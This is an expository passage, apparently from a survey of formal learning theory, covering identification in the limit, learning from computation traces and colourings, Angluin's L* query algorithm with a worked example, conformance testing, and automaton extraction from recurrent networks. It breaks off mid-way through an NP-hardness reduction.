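In *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit with Noise*, Butoi and Cotterell (2026) considered learners that can ask a few questions about the target, must continue a given prompt, or must cope with some false examples. For regular languages, a few questions can sometimes exponentially reduce the bound on the number of examples needed, while a fixed number of false examples raises it only slightly. For context-free languages, there is still no program that can compute a bound in any of these settings.

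These enormous numbers measure when the last mistake happens, not how many mistakes there are. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold, 2026) gives an algorithm that makes at most log₂ N mistakes on a collection of N languages. The algorithm assigns each language a weight and outputs the unseen string for which the languages containing it have the greatest total weight. If the output is later found to be outside a language that is still possible, that language's weight doubles, so the learner can't keep outputting strings outside the target language.

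For infinite lists, the number of mistakes a similar algorithm makes grows only logarithmically with the target's position, but the algorithm cannot keep all the earlier guarantees about when the last mistake comes. With two context-free languages, the learner makes at most one mistake, but no program can compute, for every pair of grammars, how late that mistake might come.

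## Learning programs from outputs alone and from records of the computation

Most programs do more than accept or reject a string. They add numbers, sort lists or reverse words, and someone watching from outside sees pairs of an input x and an output f(x). Gold's identification in the limit carries over to such functions: the data are the pairs for all inputs, in any order, and the guesses are programs. (Gold had already studied computations that converge without ever halting in a 1965 paper, as the online blueprint *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* recounts.)

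For functions, the difference between a text and an informant disappears. A function has only one value at each input, so the pair (3, 9) also rules out (3, 8) and every other pair that starts with 3. No guess can be too large in the way that a* was too large for its finite subsets. But a learner can still fail because it lacks computing power.

### A function that defeats a given learner

Gold proved that no computable learner identifies every total computable function. A function is total computable if it has a value at every input and some program computes it. The result already follows from the adversary argument against learners of the decidable languages, but a more direct proof works by making the learner's guesses wrong one after another.

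Suppose a learner M identifies all these functions. An adversary defines f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on, in order:

1. Write down 0 as the next value, again and again, and note the program that M guesses after each one. Run all these programs side by side, each on the first input whose value M had not yet seen when it made the guess.
2. When one of the programs halts with some output y, go back to the input it was running on and give f a different value there: 1 if y is 0, and 0 otherwise. Discard any zeros written from that input on.
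3. Start again from the next input.

Every round ends, because if the zeros went on forever, f would be computable and M would settle on a correct program for it, which would halt on every input and so end the round. So f has a value for every input, and it is computable because a program can carry out the whole construction, including running M. But in every round M outputs a program that is wrong about the next value of f, so it never settles on a correct program for f.

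For example, if M guesses "always 0" after three zeros, the adversary sets f(3) = 1. If M then guesses "0 everywhere except at 3", the adversary makes some later value nonzero.

### Programs with a clock

The proof depends on allowing functions that take any amount of time to compute. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* shows that inputs and outputs are enough to learn a class of functions if each function can be computed within some bound from a fixed family of time bounds, as is true of the functions computable in polynomial time.

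The learner can list pairs of a program and a number k. It runs each program on an input of n symbols for at most nᵏ + k steps and takes the output to be 0 if the program hasn't finished. With k = 3 and an input of ten symbols, the program gets 1,003 steps. Every pair therefore gives an answer for every input, and the list includes a program for every polynomial-time function, paired with a large enough k. Identification by enumeration then works as it did for the primitive recursive languages.

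Clocks with much longer time limits also work, such as bounds of the form 2ᵏⁿ + k, which leave enough time to decide any context-sensitive language. Without a clock, the learner fails because it cannot determine how long to wait, not because the machines are too powerful. The programs on the list are already ordinary Turing machine programs, with as much tape as they have time to use. No program can list enough time bounds to cover all computable functions, because for any such list, some computable function takes longer than every bound on it.

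### A rough bound on the running time

A candidate program may have given the right output for every input so far except input 7, on which it is still running. A learner that waits for it to finish could wait forever, but giving up may mean rejecting a correct program that is merely slow.

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* removes this problem by adding an upper bound on the running time to each example. If the learner receives the input 7, the output 49 and the bound 10,000, it runs the candidate for up to 10,000 steps and drops it if it hasn't printed 49 by then, so each check takes a limited time. The program whose running time the bounds describe passes every check, and any other candidate that passes every check also computes f. The learner therefore identifies every total computable function, though it may reject some correct programs for being too slow.

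The bound can be very rough. The argument still holds if the program finished in twelve steps and the bound was 10,000. It holds even if the bound is too low by some unknown constant factor, because the learner could list pairs of a program and a factor.

### Watching the tape

*Learning Algorithms in the Limit* also considers a learner that sees much more than a time bound. The learner watches a Turing machine read, write and move on its tape but can't see the machine's internal state. The paper calls these records policy trajectories, and learning a computable function from them reduces to inferring a finite-state transducer from inputs and outputs.

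This is because a Turing machine's finite control is itself a transducer. At each step it reads one symbol from the tape and outputs a symbol to write and a direction to move. The tape can grow without limit, but it is visible. Only the control's current state is hidden, and the control has finitely many states.

For example, a small machine can check whether a string of a's and b's is balanced, with a as the opening bracket and b as the closing one. No finite automaton can do this for strings of every length. The machine crosses off the first a, goes right to cross off the next b, returns to the left end and repeats. It has three states, Find, Match and Return, and starts in Find on the first symbol.

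| State | Reads a | Reads b | Reads x (crossed off) | Reads a blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Writes x, goes right, switches to Match | Rejects | Goes right | Accepts |
| Match | Goes right | Writes x, goes left, switches to Return | Goes right | Rejects |
| Return | Goes left | Never happens | Goes left | Goes right, switches to Find |

On the input ab, an observer sees the machine read a, b, x, blank, x, x, blank. It crosses off the a and the b, goes left past the x, turns right at the blank, passes both x's and accepts at the second blank. On the input a, the machine crosses off the a, reads a blank and rejects. The observer has seen three different reactions to a blank (turning right, accepting and rejecting), so the control must have at least three states.

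If the observer knows that the control has at most three states, the runs on aaabbb, a and b determine every entry in the table except the one that is never used. For example, in the run on aaabbb, the machine passes over two a's in a row after crossing off the first, which it can do only if it stays in Match after reading an a. The observer of the tape therefore has a program that works for balanced strings of any length, while someone who saw only the outputs would know just the answers for these three strings, "yes", "no" and "no".

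Without a limit on the number of states, Moore's theorem applies to the control as it does to any finite machine, so the observer can settle on the right table but never be certain of it. Unlike in ordinary experiments on a transducer, the observer can choose what to write on the tape at the start but can't feed the control arbitrary sequences of symbols, because the control reads only what its own computation puts in front of it. In the example, nobody can find out what Return would do with a b.

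### No short list of decisive examples

Some of the control's transitions may occur only after an extremely long computation. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* uses this to prove a negative result about characteristic sets. A characteristic set for a function is a finite set of examples from which the learner guesses a correct program, and still does so when given any further examples of the function. Finite automata have small characteristic sets. For functions computable in linear time, however, no program can compute such sets, and their total size can't be bounded by a polynomial in the size of the machine, even if the learner sees the tape.

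The reason is the halting problem. For any Turing machine T, we can write two programs that simulate it. Given an input of n symbols, both run T for n steps on a second tape, which starts blank. Program A then outputs 1 if T has halted and 0 if it hasn't. Program B always outputs 0.

If T never halts, the two programs compute the same function. If T halts after a million steps, they compute different functions, but on inputs shorter than a million symbols they print the same output and do the same things on their tapes. At least one of the characteristic sets of A and B must then contain an input of at least a million symbols. Otherwise the learner could receive all the examples in both sets, the data would be the same whichever program was the target, and the learner would have to guess both functions at once.

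A method for computing these sets would therefore decide whether T halts. It would be enough to find the longest input in the two sets and simulate T for that many steps. If T was still running after that, it would never halt. A polynomial bound on the size of the sets would make the same test possible, but no such test exists. Identification in the limit is still possible because the decisive example eventually arrives, but no method can calculate from the program how long that example must be.

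### Positive examples with a complete trace

These results concern functions, where every example also carries negative information. In *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace*, Peng, Saberi and Velegkas (2026) studied Gold's harder setting, learning from text, but gave the learner a trace of the machine's computation as it accepts each string. For a finite automaton, the trace is the sequence of states. For a Turing machine, it also includes the whole tape and the head's position at every step. With perfect traces, a learner can identify every language that a Turing machine recognises.

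The learner starts with a machine that rejects everything and adds each new transition that appears in a trace. Any transition it hasn't seen leads to rejection, so this partial copy of the real machine never accepts a string outside the target language. The real machine has finitely many transitions, so after finitely many examples the learner has seen every one that occurs in an accepting run, and its copy is then correct.

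The bracket machine can use eleven transitions. A trace of the single string aabb contains nine of them. The other two lead to rejection, which the learner assumes by default, so the trace of one positive example is enough to learn the language of balanced brackets.

The adversary in Gold's proof relied on the fact that any finite set of strings from a* also fits a finite subset of a*. The traces differ, however, because an automaton for a finite language must enter a new state with every a in a string it accepts, while any finite automaton for a* eventually returns to an earlier state. Once the learner has seen a state repeat in the trace of an accepted string of a's, it can rule out every finite language.

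The theorem covers even undecidable languages, such as the language of Turing machines that halt, because an accepting run is finite and so has a finite trace. In Gold's model, neither a text nor an informant was enough to learn the recursively enumerable languages.

### Damaged traces

Peng and colleagues also let an adversary corrupt the traces, by deleting, inserting or changing steps. How much damage a learner can survive depends on the level of the hierarchy. A summary of *Language Identification in the Limit with Computational Trace* on the site Paper Notes gives the thresholds:

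| Machine | A fixed share of each trace corrupted | A share that shrinks to zero as traces grow | A fixed number of errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | Identifiable, even at 99.9% | Identifiable | Identifiable |
| Deterministic pushdown automaton | Not identifiable | Identifiable | Identifiable |
| Turing machine | Not identifiable | Not identifiable | Identifiable |

A learner with corrupted traces can't just copy the transitions, because some are false. Instead, it uses the number of different states it has seen as evidence of the machine's size. A finite automaton can produce new states only finitely often, and once they stop appearing, the states already seen put a limit on its size. Automata within that limit recognize only finitely many languages, and any finite class of languages is identifiable from text.

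A stack can make the decisive part of a run easy to hide. Consider the language of strings with n a's followed by 20n b's, and versions of it that cap n. A pushdown automaton can check the cap while it reads the a's, then empty its stack during the b's in a way that can look the same for every cap. The a's take up less than 5% of the trace. If an adversary erases this part of the trace, the learner can no longer distinguish one cap from another, or from no cap at all. Erasing it doesn't hide the cap in a finite automaton's run, because without a stack the automaton must keep track of n in its states throughout the b's.

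A Turing machine can make the cap even harder to find in the trace. It could check the cap in its first n steps and spend the next n² on irrelevant work, so the share of steps that check the cap approaches zero as n grows.

### A few colours instead of a machine

Traces like these are very detailed, and they require a machine. Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Language Identification with Succinct Machine-Independent Traces*, asked whether a much coarser annotation would be enough. In their model, each language has a rule that assigns a colour to every prefix of a string, including the empty string and the whole string. The colour can depend only on the language and the prefix. The learner knows the rules and sees each string of the target language with its colours.

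If the alphabet has k symbols, k + 1 colours are enough to identify any countable collection of languages from positive examples. Each colour is the number of symbols that could come next in some string of the language, plus one if the part read so far is itself in the language. The table shows the colours for aabb in two languages.

| Part read so far | Colour in aⁿbⁿ with no limit on n | Colour in aⁿbⁿ with n at most 2 |
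|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 1 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| aa | 2 | 1 |
| aab | 1 | 1 |
| aabb | 1 | 1 |

After aa, the full language aⁿbⁿ allows another a or a b, while the version capped at n = 2 allows only a b. No learner can identify both aⁿbⁿ and every capped version of it from plain text. Three colours make this possible, because the string at the cap shows that no further a could have followed.

To see that this always works, suppose the learner's guess L′ contains all of the target L and another string z. If some string of L begins with z, L and L′ give that string different colours at the point where z ends, because z is a complete string of L′ but not of L. If no string of L begins with z, consider the longest prefix of z that begins a string of L. The next symbol of z can follow that prefix in L′ but not in L, so the counts differ there. Either way, a coloured string of L eventually rules out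 L′. Guesses that lack a string of the target fail when that string appears, so the learner can use enumeration as if it had an informant.

Marking only whether each beginning is in the language wouldn't be enough. Charikar and colleagues consider a collection containing the language of all binary strings and, for each i, the language of binary strings that don't start with i ones. Every beginning of a string in one of these languages is also in that language, so every mark would be the same. An earlier scheme by Bhattamishra, Hahn and Kanade also listed which symbols could come next. This takes 2ᵏ⁺¹ annotations, which is over 134 million for an alphabet of 26 letters, compared with 27 colours for the count. They found that learning with these labels can still be computationally intractable.

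The colouring also works despite some errors if it uses more colours. With a binary alphabet and at most one wrong colour per trace, 64 colours are enough for languages that aren't extremely small. If all the languages are regular and infinite, two colours are enough when there are no errors, but the rule for colouring each language then depends on which other languages are in the collection.

### One bit per string

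Charikar, Kleinberg and Pabbaraju (2026), in *Globally Consistent Coloring Schemes for Language Identification*, reduced the annotation to a single bit at the end of each string. This is enough for any countable collection of infinite languages, at any level of the hierarchy. They go through all pairs of languages in which one contains the other. For each pair, they pick a string in the smaller language, longer than any picked before, and colour it red in that language and blue in the larger one. All other strings are blue. If the learner wrongly guesses the larger language, the red string will show that the guess is wrong.

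Whoever assigns the colours has to know all the rival languages beforehand, but in practice an annotator usually knows and explains only one. Charikar and colleagues therefore asked for a single fixed scheme that colours every infinite language and works whichever countable collection the target belongs to. They proved that such a scheme exists with two colours, but nobody could write it down. The proof goes through the uncountably many infinite languages in an order whose existence depends on the axiom of choice, and each language's red strings are chosen to avoid a clash with any earlier language.

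This can't be fixed, because with any finite number of colours at the end of the string, no scheme that works for all collections is Borel, and practically every explicitly defined rule is Borel. The idea is simplest with two colours and a rule that depends only on which strings, up to the one being coloured, belong to the language. We try to build a smaller language A and a larger language B side by side. At each stage, we look for a block of new strings such that adding the whole block to B, and only its last string to A, gives that last string the same colour in both.

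If this always succeeds, A is a proper subset of B, and a learner can never use the colours to tell them apart. If it fails at some stage, then for every possible block, the last string has the opposite colour in B from the one it would have in A. Since there are only two colours, the last string alone then determines its colour in B. All languages that continue B from that stage give the same colours to the strings they share, so again a learner can't use the colours to tell them apart. A longer version of the argument builds a whole collection that no learner can identify, and a theorem of Galvin and Prikry extends it to all Borel rules.

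This limit does not apply to the k + 1 colours because they form a sequence, and the number of possible sequences grows with the length of the string.

### Whether a designed trace gives the answer away

The obvious objection is that the annotation may give the learner what it was supposed to find out. The definition of a colouring allows this, even with two colours and an explicit rule. For example, the rule can list all strings over the alphabet in a fixed order and make the nth colour in every trace red if the nth string on the list belongs to the target and blue if it doesn't. This rule is allowed because each colour depends only on how many symbols have come so far. An infinite language contains longer and longer strings, so their traces eventually label every string on the list, which gives the learner the same information as an informant.

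So a scheme can give the answer away even if it uses few colours or its rule ignores the rest of the collection. The scheme that counts possible next symbols also supplies negative information, since a 1 after aa means that no string in the language begins with aaa. But each colour in that scheme describes the point where it appears. Similarly, someone who knows a game could write the number of legal moves beside each move without thinking about any other game.

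Complete machine traces are open to a different form of the objection. They record the state before and after each step, so the learner reads the program's table instead of inferring it. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* hides the state, which leaves the learner something to infer, though how much depends on the machine. In one of the paper's proofs, the machine writes a fresh symbol for each transition, so the tape shows which transition it made.

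The objection is weakest against the time bounds. The learner uses them only to determine when it can stop waiting, and it succeeds with any valid bounds, however loose, so it can't depend on a message hidden in them.

### Worked solutions in real data

Charikar and colleagues motivate their model with commented computer code, step-by-step mathematics and the intermediate text that language models write before an answer. They argue, without measurements, that these annotations rarely correspond to a machine's states. A comment in a program has its own vocabulary and covers many steps at once.

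A worked solution is closer to a tape than to a complete trace. When a student writes out a long multiplication, the page shows the partial products and perhaps the carried digits, but not the rule the student followed to choose each step. That rule corresponds to the finite control, and a reader has to infer it from what the student read and wrote. The colours of the k + 1 scheme have no obvious counterpart on the page, because people seldom note how many other continuations would have been acceptable.

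Real solutions also leave steps out. Someone who skips one step in ten skips more steps as the problems get longer, and eventually exceeds the fixed limit on errors per trace that the positive result on Turing machines requires. The theorem also assumes that all the traces come from one machine, while solutions in a textbook or on a website come from people who use different methods and sometimes make mistakes. On the other hand, the adversary in the theorem erases the steps that matter most, whereas people tend to skip routine ones, which a reader can often recover from another solution that includes them.

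## Learning an automaton by asking it questions

Even without traces, a learner can get more information from a black box by choosing which inputs to try. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that two kinds of question are enough to learn any regular language exactly and efficiently.

In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string is in the language. In an equivalence query, the learner presents an automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong. Angluin called someone who can answer both kinds of query a minimally adequate teacher, and her algorithm is called L*.

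### The observation table

L* records the answers in a table. Each row stands for the beginning of a string and each column for an ending. The cell contains 1 if the beginning followed by the ending is in the language, and 0 otherwise. If two beginnings have different rows, some ending produces a string in the language when added to one but not the other, so they can't lead to the same state. This is Nerode's test for how much memory a language requires, limited to the endings tried so far.

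The beginnings in the upper part of the table are candidate states. The lower part extends each of them by one symbol to show where the transitions lead. Before the learner builds an automaton, the table must have two properties, which Björklund, Björklund and Martens define in *Learning Algorithms*. The table is closed if every lower row is identical to some upper row. If a lower row matches no upper row, a transition leads to a state missing from the upper part, so the learner moves that row's beginning up. The table is consistent if any two beginnings with identical upper rows still have identical rows after the same symbol is added to both. If they don't, the two beginnings represent different states, and the learner adds a column for an ending that separates them.

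Once the table is closed and consistent, each distinct upper row becomes a state, and the learner asks an equivalence query. If it gets a counterexample, it adds that string and all its prefixes to the upper part and continues.

### A complete run

Suppose the target is the language of binary strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three. The learner starts with the empty string ε as both its only candidate state and its only ending.

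1. It asks about ε, 0 and 1 and gets "yes", "yes" and "no". The row for 1 matches no upper row, so the table isn't closed. The learner moves 1 to the upper part and asks about 10 and 11. Both answers are "no".

| Part of the table | Beginning | Followed by ε |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 1 |
| Upper | 1 | 0 |
| Lower | 0 | 1 |
| Lower | 10 | 0 |
| Lower | 11 | 0 |

2. The table is now closed and consistent. It gives an automaton with two states, which accepts a string until the first 1 and rejects it from then on. The learner asks whether this is correct, and the teacher answers "no" with the counterexample 111.

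3. The learner adds 11 and 111 to the upper part and asks about 110, 1110 and 1111. It already knows that 111 is in the language, because the automaton wrongly rejected it.

4. The rows for 1 and 11 are both 0. But adding a 1 to each gives 11, which is outside the language, and 111, which is inside. The table is inconsistent, so the learner adds the ending 1 as a second column. Five of the new cells require a query: 01, 101, 1101, 11101 and 11111.

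| Part of the table | Beginning | Followed by ε | Followed by 1 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | ε | 1 | 0 | A |
| Upper | 1 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Upper | 11 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Upper | 111 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Lower | 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Lower | 10 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Lower | 110 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Lower | 1110 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Lower | 1111 | 0 | 0 | B |

5. This table is closed and consistent. In the resulting automaton, each 1 moves from A to B, from B to C or from C back to A, and each 0 leaves the state unchanged. The teacher answers "yes".

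The run took 13 membership queries and two equivalence queries. The states A, B and C correspond to remainders of 0, 1 and 2 after division by three, though the learner received no information about division.

### The number of queries

L* builds the smallest automaton that fits its table. Björklund and colleagues note that any other automaton that fits the table but behaves differently has more states. After a counterexample, the next hypothesis therefore has at least one more state. If the smallest correct automaton has n states, no hypothesis can have more than n, so the learner needs at most n equivalence queries.

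The table has a size of order m²n² + mn³, where m is the length of the longest counterexample (D'Souza, 2020, *Model Learning*), and the total running time is polynomial in n and m. The dependence on m is a drawback because a teacher may return a very long counterexample, and L* adds a row for each of its prefixes.

A variant in the University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* avoids most of these queries. The learner takes a beginning of the counterexample, replaces it with the string that represents the state its hypothesis reaches there, and asks whether the membership answer changes. The answer must change at some point, because replacing nothing gives the right answer for the counterexample and replacing everything gives the hypothesis's wrong one. A binary search finds a symbol where the answer changes, and the part of the counterexample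 after that symbol is an ending that separates two beginnings the hypothesis had merged. For a binary alphabet, the variant needs at most n log₂ m + 3n² membership queries, or about 32,000 for an automaton with 100 states and counterexamples of a million symbols.

### A lock that opens on one string

Equivalence queries are hard to answer in practice, but a learner that can ask only membership queries can't be certain it has found the right automaton if nothing limits the number of states, as Moore's theorem shows. Even with a known limit, it may need to ask more queries than is feasible.

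Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, considers languages that consist of a single binary string of length n. An automaton for such a language needs only n + 2 states: one for each number of correct symbols so far, from 0 to n, and one for rejection. But an adversary can answer "no" to every membership query until only one string is left, so the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries. For n = 40, this is more than a trillion queries for an automaton with 42 states.

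A single equivalence query is enough to open the lock. The learner proposes an automaton that rejects everything, and the only possible counterexample is the secret string. Angluin proves that the bound of 2ⁿ − 1 still holds if the teacher answers only "yes" or "no". It also holds if the learner may only propose languages with one string, because the teacher can then return the wrong guess as the counterexample.

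A learner could eventually identify any regular language with equivalence queries alone by proposing every automaton in turn, as noted in a University of Warsaw lecture. L* is efficient because it combines equivalence queries with membership queries. Equivalence queries return counterexamples the learner would be unlikely to find by itself, and membership queries let it work out what each counterexample implies about the states.

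### Tests in place of a teacher

Someone learning how a bank card behaves has no teacher. They can answer membership queries by resetting the card and trying the input, but they have to replace equivalence queries with tests.

One option is to test random strings. Suppose we accept an error rate of r and a chance d of ending up with something worse. Angluin shows that the i-th equivalence query can be replaced with

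(1/r) · (ln(1/d) + i · ln 2)

random tests, rounded up. A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a share r of the strings then passes all of them with probability at most d/2ⁱ, and these probabilities add up to at most d over all the hypotheses. For r = 1% and d = 5%, the first hypothesis needs 369 tests and the second needs 439.

This guarantee applies only to strings drawn from the same distribution as the tests. For a lock with a combination of 40 binary symbols, random testing would almost certainly approve an automaton that rejects every string. That automaton is very accurate by this standard, but it wrongly rejects the one string that opens the lock.

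Conformance testing is more systematic, and it can establish that the hypothesis is exactly right if an assumed limit on the number of states holds. The W-method, which dates from the 1970s, assumes that the box has at most k more states than the hypothesis. Each test consists of a string that leads to one of the hypothesis's states, then any string of up to k + 1 symbols, then an ending that helps to tell the states apart. If the assumption holds and the box passes all the tests, the box and the hypothesis are equivalent. The middle string has to be this long because it may take up to k symbols to reach a hidden state, and one more to check a transition out of it.

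The automaton for divisibility by three has three states. The strings ε, 1 and 11 reach these states, and the endings ε and 1 distinguish them. The number of tests, counting repeats, is therefore 3 · (2ᵏ⁺² − 1) · 2.

| Extra states allowed (k) | Tests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 |
| 1 | 42 |
| 5 | 762 |
| 10 | 24,570 |
| 20 | 25,165,818 |

Each extra state roughly doubles the number of tests when there are two input symbols, and multiplies it by about ten when there are ten. A cleverer choice of tests can't avoid exponential growth, because the extra states could affect the machine's behaviour only after one particular input sequence.

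In practice, many devices have few enough states for this to work. D'Souza's slides reproduce parts of a 2017 survey by Vaandrager, which describes models of bank cards from several countries. Learning each model took between 855 and 1,696 queries, and the models had four to eight states. These models are transducers, so the table records outputs instead of 0s and 1s. Another team built a Lego robot to press the keys of a card reader for internet banking. The four-state model of one version revealed a security flaw, and the three-state model of its successor showed that the flaw was gone.

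Learned models also help engineers compare two programs that should behave identically. *An Abstract Automata Learning Framework* (van Heerdt, 2016) describes how engineers at Philips learned models of an old component and its replacement. When the models disagreed on a string, the engineers ran both programs on it. They found an error in the new program that the existing tests had missed, and another in the old one. In a study of nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, learned models revealed new flaws in three.

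### Parsers that show where an input fails

Many programs give more information than "yes" or "no". A parser, the part of a program that checks and interprets its input, often stops at the first symbol after which no continuation could make the input valid. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) uses this behavior to define a query with three possible answers: the string is valid, it is invalid but could be extended to a valid string, or no extension could make it valid.

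To open the lock, a learner that knows there is one secret binary string can first ask whether 0 can be completed. If it can't, the string begins with 1. Each further query determines the next symbol in the same way, so 40 queries are enough for a string of 40 symbols, where membership queries might have needed a trillion.

Fernando and colleagues built PL*, a version of L* that uses these queries. Once a query shows that a beginning can't be completed, PL* fills in 0 for every longer string with that beginning, without further queries. If the final table has s endings and the alphabet has A symbols, this saves at least s(1 + A) − 1 queries. With ten endings and the 256 symbols of their experiments, it saves at least 2,569. But it saves none for the language of strings whose number of 1s is divisible by three, because every beginning can be completed.

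The team also ran PL* without a teacher, on arithmetic expressions, nested brackets, calendar dates and JSON, a common text format for data. They scored the results by F1, which is high only if the learned automaton accepts most valid strings and rejects most invalid ones. When they tested the automaton on random strings instead of asking equivalence queries, the score was 0 for all four languages. Almost no random string is a valid date, for example, so an automaton that accepts hardly anything passes the tests. The error rate on random strings was still within the promised limit in all 100 runs. When the team used prefix queries to build the test strings symbol by symbol, the best scores were close to 1. Scores were generally highest when the sampler tried to produce only valid strings.

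All four languages were regular, because the experiment capped the depth of nesting. For JSON the cap was 100, but the strings used for scoring had at most 40 characters. In the experiment's version of JSON, each level of nesting takes at least five characters, so these strings could contain at most seven levels. The score therefore can't show that PL* learned nesting up to 100 levels, let alone to unlimited depth.

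### Query learning above the regular level

A program can easily check whether two finite automata are equivalent, so a teacher who knows the target can use one to answer equivalence queries. No program can do this for all context-free grammars. For any Turing machine, one can write a context-free grammar that generates every string except the correct records of a halting run. This grammar generates all strings exactly when the machine never halts, so a program that could compare it with a grammar for all strings would solve the halting problem.

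This does not rule out learning with queries. A teacher with both grammars can eventually find a counterexample to any wrong hypothesis by checking strings one at a time, but may never be able to confirm a right one. A learner that needs only finitely many counterexamples would still settle on a correct grammar without being told that it had finished, as in Gold's identification in the limit.

*Inferring Input Grammars from Code with Symbolic Parsing* (2025) reports that inferring context-free grammars from a black box is computationally infeasible in general. Practical tools therefore rely on rules of thumb that suit real input formats or read the program's code. Efficient algorithms with guarantees either use more informative queries or work for only some context-free languages.

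Yasubumi Sakakibara's algorithm, which Fernando and colleagues describe, learns every context-free language in polynomial time, but its queries are about trees. A tree shows how a grammar groups the symbols of a string, without naming the nonterminals. The learner queries whether a given tree is correct, and the counterexamples it receives are also trees. The trees show where each nested part begins and ends, and finding those boundaries is much of what makes a context-free language hard to learn. It is unclear who could answer such queries about a real program.

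In a visibly pushdown language, each symbol determines whether the machine adds a token to its stack, removes one, or leaves the stack unchanged. A learner that knows which symbols do which can follow the height of the stack without seeing the machine, and L* can be adapted to learn what the stack and states do. The language aⁿbⁿ is visibly pushdown, since each a can add a token and each b can remove one. The language of strings followed by a marker and their mirror image is not, because each symbol has to add a token before the marker and remove one after it.

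Angluin also describes a learner that knows the nonterminals of the target grammar and can ask whether a particular one generates a particular string. This is like asking a linguist whether "the old cat" is a noun phrase. If each rule has at most a fixed number k of nonterminals on its right-hand side, the learner can use these queries and equivalence queries to learn the grammar in polynomial time.

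Angluin reports that Berman and Roos learned deterministic one-counter automata using only membership and equivalence queries. The learner can assume that the machine has a single counter, which makes the task easier. Some later algorithms also let the learner ask for the counter's value. In an even smaller class, each symbol has a fixed whole-number weight, and a string belongs to the language if its weights add up to zero without the running total ever going below zero. Balanced brackets are an example, with weights of 1 and −1. Angluin's learner for this class only asks whether the target has a string in common with another language in the class. If the answer is the shared string abb, the weights of one a and two b's must add up to zero, so a's weight is −2 times b's.

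Alexander Clark, whose substitutable languages can be learned from text, also found a larger class that needs only L*'s two kinds of query. The rows of the table are now pieces of strings, and the columns are contexts. The algorithm works if the language has a grammar in which all the strings from any one nonterminal have exactly the same contexts. (The grammar may have several start symbols.)

This class contains all regular languages and also aⁿbⁿ, which is not substitutable. The strings ab, aabb and aaabbb all have the same contexts, with some number of a's on the left and the same number of b's on the right. But the class does not contain the language of binary palindromes. In that language, any two different strings have different contexts, so each nonterminal could generate only one string, and no finite grammar of this kind could generate all the palindromes.

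### Extracting an automaton from a neural network

A recurrent neural network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its internal state, a list of numbers, after each symbol. If the network has learned to accept or reject strings, L* can use it as the black box. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav did this in their 2018 paper *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*.

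To answer a membership query, they ran the network on the string. For equivalence queries, they divided the network's possible internal states into regions and treated each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. They compared this automaton with L*'s hypothesis and ran the network on any string where the two disagreed. If the hypothesis was wrong, the string was a counterexample for L*. If the rougher automaton was wrong, they divided its regions more finely.

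One of their networks had learned to recognise a simple form of email address and made no mistakes on its training or test data. But the extraction found short strings, such as "25.net", that the network wrongly accepted as addresses.

Such a counterexample proves that the network makes a mistake, since anyone can check it by running the network on it again. The table also gives a lower bound on the network's memory. Its entries are the network's outputs, so if it has 20 different rows, no automaton with fewer than 20 states can match the network on all strings.

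The extracted automaton does not prove how the network behaves on untested strings. Conformance testing could settle this in principle, because a computer stores the network's internal state with finite precision, so the number of possible states is finite. But a state made up of 100 32-bit numbers has up to 2³²⁰⁰ possible values, and a test suite for that many states would be too large to run. Matching behaviour also does not show that the network works the way the automaton does.

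L* can only produce finite automata, so extracting one from a network is not evidence that the network has learned a regular language. When Weiss and colleagues applied L* to a network trained on balanced brackets, successive hypothesis automata handled nesting to depths of 1, 2 and 4. A network that could count without limit and one that fails at depth 50 would both give this sequence.

In *Synthesizing Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021), Daniel Yellin and Gail Weiss used the sequence of automata itself as data. Their algorithm looks for a pattern in how each automaton grows out of the one before and turns this pattern into a context-free grammar. The grammar predicts what the network would do on more deeply nested strings, and running the network on such strings can show that the prediction is wrong.

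## The computational cost of inferring automata

L* is fast because the learner chooses which strings to ask about. A learner given a fixed set of labelled strings may have no fast way to infer the automaton, even if the strings contain enough information to identify it.

Suppose the strings are binary and the hidden automaton has at most 1,000 states, so there are about 10⁶³⁰¹ ways to fill in its table. An automaton that mislabels more than 1% of strings fits m random examples with probability at most 0.99ᵐ. With 1.5 million examples, the chance that any such automaton fits them all is below 5%. So if the learner finds an automaton with at most 1,000 states that fits the examples, it can be fairly confident of labelling at least 99% of new strings from the same source correctly. A laptop can store that many examples, but no computer could try 10⁶³⁰¹ tables, so the learner needs a method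 whose running time is polynomial in the size of the data and the automaton.

### Merging states and colouring graphs

A tree with one path for each example string is an automaton that fits the data and is easy to build, but it only stores the examples. To generalise, the learner has to merge states, and a natural goal is to have as few as possible. In 1978 Gold and Angluin each proved that finding the smallest consistent automaton is NP-hard (strictly, for a variant that puts the output on the last transition).

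NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and an NP-complete problem is both NP-hard and in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem.

*Learning deterministic finite-state machines from the prefixes of a single string* (Dumitru, Yoshinaka and Shinohara, 2026) presents a slightly modified version of a later proof by Chenyi Zhang, which starts from graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and a colouring must give different colours to any two points joined by a line. Deciding whether K colours are enough is NP-complete.

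Take three points, 1, 2 and 3, with a line p between 1 and 2 and a line q between 2 and 3. Two colours are enough, with 1 and 3 red and 2 blue. To turn the graph into a learning problem, we use each point and each line as a symbol and label these strings:

| Part of the graph | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The points | ε | 1, 2, 3 |
| Line p, between 1 and 2 | 1p | 2p |
| Line q, between 2 and 3 | 2q | 3q |

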